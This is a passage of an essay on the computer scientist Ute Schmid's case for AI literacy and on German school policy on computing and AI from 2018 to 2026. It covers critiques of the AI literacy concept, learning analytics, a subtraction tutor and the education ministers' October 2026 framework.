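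For other decisions, understanding machine learning helps much less. Two people who understand neural networks can disagree about whether robots belong in nursing homes, because they value human care differently. Understanding how the networks work also does not settle whether machines might take over the world. Geoffrey Hinton, whose doctoral student built one of the neural networks on Schmid's slides, has publicly warned of that danger.

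### Is AI literacy a competence at all?

The education researchers Kerres and von Querfurth object to the concept of AI literacy itself. They question whether it is new, observing that each new technology brings new policy papers under a new label, while the core remains the informed, responsible and reflective use of digital media. They also criticise these papers for lacking empirically grounded models of the competence they describe. More fundamentally, they doubt that anyone can isolate a single digital competence when digital technology is part of almost everything people do.

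Berger-Konen (2025) also finds shortcomings in the focus on competences and proposes thinking about AI from the broader level of education. In August 2026, News4teachers reported on an education researcher who considers the concept of AI competence problematic (*Alle reden über mehr "KI-Kompetenz" in der Schule*, 2026).

Schmid can concede some of this. In their foreword to *KIBIS 2025*, she and her co-editors describe AI literacy as an extension of media and computing skills. Her argument requires only that people need to know some things that older lessons left out, such as how a model can learn the wrong rule from correct examples. She also says that people need to know the subject, so she does not treat AI literacy as a skill that works in isolation.

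Her answer to the complaint about evidence is weaker. Researchers can test parts of AI literacy. In the same proceedings, for example, Sven Baumer, Franz Jetzinger and Tilman Michaeli report that computer science teachers knew significantly more about AI after a training course than before it. But a test of what a course taught does not model the whole competence or show that people with more AI literacy make better decisions.

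Kerres and von Querfurth also have a deeper disagreement with Schmid about control. Schmid wants AI to be a tool that complements human skills and leaves decisions to people. Kerres and von Querfurth think the idea of a person mastering a tool no longer fits. They propose "distributed competence", in which the ability to achieve things belongs to people and AI systems together. They regard the loss of control as a lasting change in society that new curricula cannot undo, though they admit that it is far from certain how well their theory holds up.

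Even if they are right about how people work with AI, Schmid's point about democracy still holds. A person may write a text with a chatbot, but only the person votes on whether a hospital or school should use the chatbot.

### Her estimates of what AI can do

When Schmid argues for AI literacy, she often also rates AI's abilities as low. In *It's always impressive to realise what humans can do*, a bidt interview about her background in psychology and computer science, she said that knowing how humans learn helps people who build learning programs, and that comparing the programs with humans sometimes calls for humility about what the programs cannot do. *Digital Literacy for All!* describes machine-learning systems as still far from human intelligence.

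In her October 2024 slides, Schmid wrote that ChatGPT cannot do common-sense reasoning. Her evidence was an answer it gave in June 2023 to a question by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, although she noted on another slide that ChatGPT now got most of her older examples right. She also wrote that general intelligence requires consciousness, including inner experience and the ability to think about one's own thinking. She repeated this in 2025 and added self-awareness.

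Newer systems can disprove the claim about common sense by answering the questions correctly. The claim about consciousness is closer to a definition, because a system could do every task a person can do and still lack general intelligence in Schmid's sense. We can therefore infer little from it about what AI will be able to do.

Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis was a central assumption in computer science about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, so people could accept it without having to trust the AI.

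Most of Schmid's argument does not depend on her estimates. Even a very capable model learns from data and can make mistakes, and in this case the proof checker guaranteed that the result was correct. A democracy also has more decisions to make as systems become more capable.

Her judgement about who expects too much of AI does depend on them. Knowing how text generators work can also mislead people. They produce sequences of words, but it does not follow that those words cannot solve a problem that no one had solved before. A teacher who presents a lack of common sense as a permanent fact about AI would repeat the fault Schmid's group found in lessons about where to click.

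## What she has asked of German schools, and what ministers decided, 2018 to 2026

If everybody needs some understanding of machine learning, schools are the obvious place to teach it, because they also reach people who will never attend an evening lecture. But Germany's primary schools generally have no separate computing subject, and Schmid did not want them to add one.

### Ten hours a year, but no new subject

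In their 2018 article on computing in primary schools, Schmid and colleagues argue that the curriculum is already too full, and that a new subject would either fill it further or take lessons from other subjects. They add that many parents reject the idea and rightly want their children to learn reading, writing and arithmetic first. They would rather have teachers cover computing within existing subjects, for up to ten hours a year, or roughly 15 minutes a week.

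In art, for example, children can explore pixels through a digital design project. In mathematics, they already carry out an algorithm when they subtract on paper, and in German lessons they write one when they describe a procedure step by step.

The article was partly a response to the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computing society. In September 2017 one of its committees had adopted draft recommendations on what children should know about computing by the end of second and fourth grade. The draft covered five areas: information and data, algorithms, languages and automata, computing systems, and the relationship between computing, people and society.

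Schmid and colleagues call the draft an important first step, but they do not think a primary teacher could teach from it, because short statements of goals, even with a glossary, are not enough for a teacher with no background in computing to plan a lesson. At the time, only North Rhine-Westphalia was developing and trying out lessons to go with the draft, on three topics. Schmid and colleagues make the same complaint about hardware that comes without teaching material, and they warn against simply cutting down the secondary-school curriculum for younger children.

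An obvious weakness of the plan is that nobody is responsible for ten hours that belong to no subject, so a teacher who is nervous about computing can easily drop them. But primary teachers often teach several subjects to the same class, so a project that combines art and mathematics needs less coordination than in secondary school.

### The case for a compulsory subject

The Stifterverband, an association that promotes education and research, wants all pupils to have computing lessons. Citing data from the National Educational Panel Study, which follows people through their education, it says that a separate compulsory subject contributes most to pupils' skills and that teaching computing within other subjects is not enough. Compulsory lessons help girls in particular to catch up. In states that require computing in lower secondary school, more pupils choose it later, and those later courses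 have a more even balance of girls and boys.

The point about girls is strong, because an optional subject mostly attracts pupils who are already interested. But states that introduced compulsory computing may also differ in other ways, such as how many trained teachers they have. The figures on later course choices come from secondary schools, where pupils have specialist teachers, so they are weak evidence of what would work for seven-year-olds.

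The Stifterverband gives two further reasons for caution about spreading computing across subjects in its comparison of European countries. Teachers may treat computers only as a tool, and the other subjects may not make enough room for computing. It cites a 2022 European Commission report on 37 countries, 28 of which had compulsory computing in primary school, lower secondary school or both. Computing was a separate subject in 18 of these and part of another compulsory subject in ten. Germany was among the nine countries with no nationwide requirement.

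The KMK has a scientific commission, the SWK, in which 16 education researchers advise the ministers independently. The commission addressed the question in its September 2022 report, *Digitalisierung im Bildungssystem*. SWK (2022) recommended that *Sachunterricht*, a primary school subject that combines science and social studies, cover topics such as how robots work. It also recommended that every state make digital education a binding part of its plans for kindergartens, and that computing be a compulsory subject in lower secondary school. The Gesellschaft für Informatik welcomed the proposal for a compulsory subject the same day, in *Fachleute der Kultusministerkonferenz empfehlen die Einführung des Pflichtfaches Informatik* (2022).

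The SWK's advice for primary schools is close to Schmid's, but it places computing in a single existing subject. This makes it clearer who has to teach it, which partly answers the Stifterverband's objection. The two approaches can also be combined. In their more recent edited collection, *Informatische Bildung in der Grundschule*, Grey, Schmitz and colleagues (2025) want computing both in *Sachunterricht* and across other subjects.

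The advice on secondary schools is also consistent with the 2018 article. Schmid and colleagues find the existing teaching concepts for older pupils convincing, and they expect those pupils to return to pixels and sorting in more depth. They object to a new subject in primary school but take no position on whether computing should be compulsory later.

### AI as a subject and as a tool

ChatGPT gave schools a more urgent problem, because pupils began using it whether or not they had been taught about it. Scheiter, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule*, cite a 2024 Vodafone foundation survey of 14- to 20-year-olds in which only 7 percent reported a general ban on AI at their school. 38 percent said AI played no role there, and another 38 percent said there were no common rules and its use depended on the teacher. In October 2024 the KMK published recommendations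 to help the states' school administrations support competent and age-appropriate use of AI.

In her slides from the end of that month, Schmid distinguishes between AI as a subject and AI as a teaching tool, which such debates often conflate. The subject includes machine learning, the mistake of attributing human qualities to programs, using AI tools competently and checking their output critically. Teaching tools include tutoring programs, software that analyses pupils' data, and chatbots that help teachers prepare lessons or mark work.

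The distinction matters when a school decides what to buy, because pupils can use an AI tool every day without finding out how it works. Using some parcels and a few coins, they can learn how a program learns from examples.

Schmid's main rule for tools is that teaching aims come first. She is particularly wary of learning analytics, software that collects data about pupils' work to score them or predict how they will do. Because this software needs data, a school may move work onto screens even where this does not help anybody learn. Multiple-choice answers are also easier to score than open ones, although open tasks do more to encourage and test understanding.

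She accepts points and other game elements where pupils simply have to memorise something, such as vocabulary, capital cities or times tables. She fears that using them more widely would bring back behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained learning through rewards for correct responses.

Her point about multiple choice may matter less as programs get better at assessing written answers. Scheiter and colleagues note that programs can already suggest marks for texts in situations they have been trained for. Better marking would not remove her other worry, that teachers may accept a wrong prediction and stigmatise a pupil.

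An example with invented figures shows how easily this could happen. Suppose 10 of 200 pupils will fail the year. A program flags 8 of them, but also 19 of the 190 who will pass. It classifies 179 of the 200 pupils correctly, or almost 90 percent, which sounds reliable. Yet 19 of the 27 pupils it flags would have passed. A teacher who knows only the 90 percent figure could treat all 27 as likely failures.

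This is a good argument for Schmid's proposal to include the basics of data science and statistics in teacher training. Her group's online course for primary teachers teaches some of this, but it is optional. The European Union's AI Act provides a further safeguard. According to Scheiter and colleagues, it bans automatic emotion recognition in education, and some systems for assessing pupils may count as high-risk.

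### A tutor for written subtraction

Schmid is much more positive about intelligent tutoring systems, which, like the Arithmetic Zoo programs, respond to a pupil's particular mistakes. Her example is Subkraki, a tutor for written subtraction. It grew out of research she published with Christina Zeller in 2016, and students at Bamberg worked on it in winter 2020.

Schmid names two techniques behind the tutor. The first is algorithmic debugging, which programmers use to find the step where a program goes wrong and which the tutor applies to the child's calculation. The second is feedback through an analogous example, a different problem with the same structure.

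The following problem is invented to show the idea and does not come from the tutor. Two children calculate 82 − 46, which is 36. Anna writes 44 and Ben writes 46. A program that only marks answers would tell both that they are wrong, but they have made different mistakes:

| | Ones | Tens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 − 6 = 6 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 36 |
| Anna | 6 − 2 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 44 |
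| Ben | 12 − 6 = 6 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 46 |

Anna takes the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, whichever number is on top. Ben borrows a ten correctly but forgets that only seven tens are left. Telling Anna to remember the borrowed ten would not help, because she has not borrowed one.

A tutor could now show Anna a worked example that also requires borrowing, such as 61 − 24 = 37. She can compare it with her own calculation and find out what she should have done, without being given the answer to her problem. The Bamberg group's kit relies on analogy in the same way.

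Not every problem shows which mistake a child has made. If the children had calculated 82 − 47, both would have written 45 instead of 35. Anna would get 7 − 2 = 5 in the ones column and Ben would get 12 − 7 = 5, so the tutor would have to set another problem to tell their mistakes apart. A single wrong answer may also be a careless slip rather than a misconception, so the tutor would need to see whether the child repeats the mistake.

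A tutor of this kind avoids some of the problems Schmid sees in learning analytics. It can compare a child's steps with the correct procedure, so it does not need records from thousands of other pupils, and its diagnosis gives a teacher useful information that a score does not. However, the method works best where someone can write down the correct procedure, which is possible for subtraction but not for an essay on a novel.

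Schmid recommends such tutors as a supplement to lessons. Her slides describe the design but include no results for children who used Subkraki. A trial could give some children an analogous example and show others the correct solution, then test both groups on new problems a few weeks later.

### Learning with AI, and despite it

A tutor tries to get the child to do the subtraction, while a chatbot will usually do it for them. Schmid sees advantages in using a chatbot this way for people who have already mastered a task, because it leaves them more time for understanding and harder problems. She adds that people need some routine work, since nobody can be creative for eight hours a day.

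She expects checking and correcting to become more important in education and memorising less important, though she considers some memorising indispensable. She thinks every subject has to reconsider its aims. A literature teacher, for instance, might ask whether writing an essay at home still makes pupils engage with the book.

In 2025 she applied this to universities in the magazine *Forschung & Lehre*. According to bidt's summary of the article, *Ute Schmid in “Forschung & Lehre” on AI in education*, universities need to decide which skills students must keep, which matter less and which are new. Schmid describes an extreme case in which students use generative AI to solve their exercise sheets and teachers use it to correct them, so nobody would have to understand the exercises.

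Her bidt project on programming with AI assumes that students can still learn the basics only by writing code themselves. It therefore looks for new exercises and exams that encourage them to do so, especially at the beginning of their degree. The assumption is reasonable, but the project still has to show how much students need to do themselves before they can judge machine-generated code.

Schmid chose the same subject for a public online lecture on 28 October 2026, "Learning with and learning despite AI". The announcement, bidt's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Bildung*, warns that people who delegate too much thinking to AI may lose important skills or never acquire them. It promises ways to design and use AI systems that counteract this.

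Never acquiring a skill is a different problem from losing one. An adult who has not subtracted on paper for years will probably still notice that 82 − 46 cannot be 44, or can relearn the method quickly. A child who has always asked a chatbot has no earlier knowledge to fall back on. Pupils also learn to recognise bad solutions partly by producing some themselves. This limits how far schools can replace solving problems with checking answers, as Schmid's emphasis on subject knowledge implies.

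Her ChatGPT lesson for primary schools largely avoids this danger because the children use the chatbot to practise checking answers, not to do their schoolwork.

The SWK published its advice on language models, *Large Language Models und ihre Potenziale im Bildungssystem*, in January 2024. According to IPN's *Large language models in education*, the commission believes state organisations must give all learners and teachers low-cost access to AI systems. It wants policymakers to promote language models within suitable learning platforms, or open models that researchers can study and whose functions and distortions are known.

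This would make Schmid's lesson easier to run. Scheiter and colleagues point out that the free version of ChatGPT often requires a personal account and sends data outside the European Union. A teacher can avoid this by typing in the questions for the whole class, but then the children do less themselves. Even with access, it is still an open question at what age children should start using a chatbot on their own, and for which tasks. By Schmid's reasoning, a seven-year-old who is still learning to write should not have a chatbot do the writing.

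### The ministers' framework of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the KMK updated the competence framework that had guided digital education in German schools for ten years, according to *KI-Update der KMK* (Pölert, 2026), an article on a teacher's blog. The ministers kept the framework's six areas of competence and added AI to them, according to their press release on bildungsklick, *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen*. The original strategy had made digital skills a task for all subjects, so the update continues the kind of integration that Schmid and colleagues wanted for primary schools in 2018.

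Many of the new requirements match things Schmid has asked for:

| Schmid's proposals and concerns | The ministers' plans |
|---|---|
| Pupils learn the basic concepts of AI, including machine learning | Pupils understand AI |
| They learn to use AI tools competently | They use AI purposefully and creatively |
| They check output and know that biased examples produce biased systems | They critically evaluate AI-generated content and possible distortions |
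| Chatbots make disinformation campaigns easier | Pupils learn to deal with deepfakes and AI-amplified disinformation |
| Citizens discuss how they want to live with AI | Pupils reflect on AI's effects on individuals and society |
| Teachers get material they can follow step by step | Schools and teachers get concrete support |
| Trainee teachers learn data science and statistics | The framework describes what pupils should learn |

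The ministers also want pupils to be open about using AI in their work and to consider data protection and ethics.

Schmid's requests and the ministers' decisions agree most closely on checking AI output. Agreement on understanding is harder to judge, because a pupil can "understand AI" by learning a definition or by working out why a perceptron selected the wrong parcel, and Schmid means only the second. Her warnings about scoring and drill concern the software schools use on pupils, so a list of pupils' competences is not the best way to address them.

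The similarities do not show that the ministers adopted her ideas, because most of these aims are common in work on AI literacy. Pölert considers the update significant mainly because it brings an international framework into German schools. The European Commission developed that framework with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD to prepare learners* lists its four parts as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

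Schmid is a member of the Bavarian AI Council, as bidt's *Prof. Dr. Ute Schmid* notes, and in 2020 she received the Rainer Markgraf Prize for teaching computer science, and AI in particular, to children, teachers and the public. Anna Stolz, who presented the new framework as president of the ministers' conference, is the education minister of Bavaria, Schmid's own state. But Schmid's seat on the state council is not evidence that she influenced the decision, which the ministers of all the states made together.

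The decision's effect in classrooms will depend on the states and their schools. Less than a week after it was made, a participant at a workshop in Ellwangen asked Pölert whether schools should already revise their digital media plans in response. Pölert writes that hardly anyone had read the decision yet. Stolz says that pupils have to acquire these skills in actual lessons, and the ministers have promised teachers help. If that help consists of general advice, teachers will face the problem Schmid and colleagues described in 2018, when the computing society had set out what children should know but primary teachers still had no lessons to teach it with.
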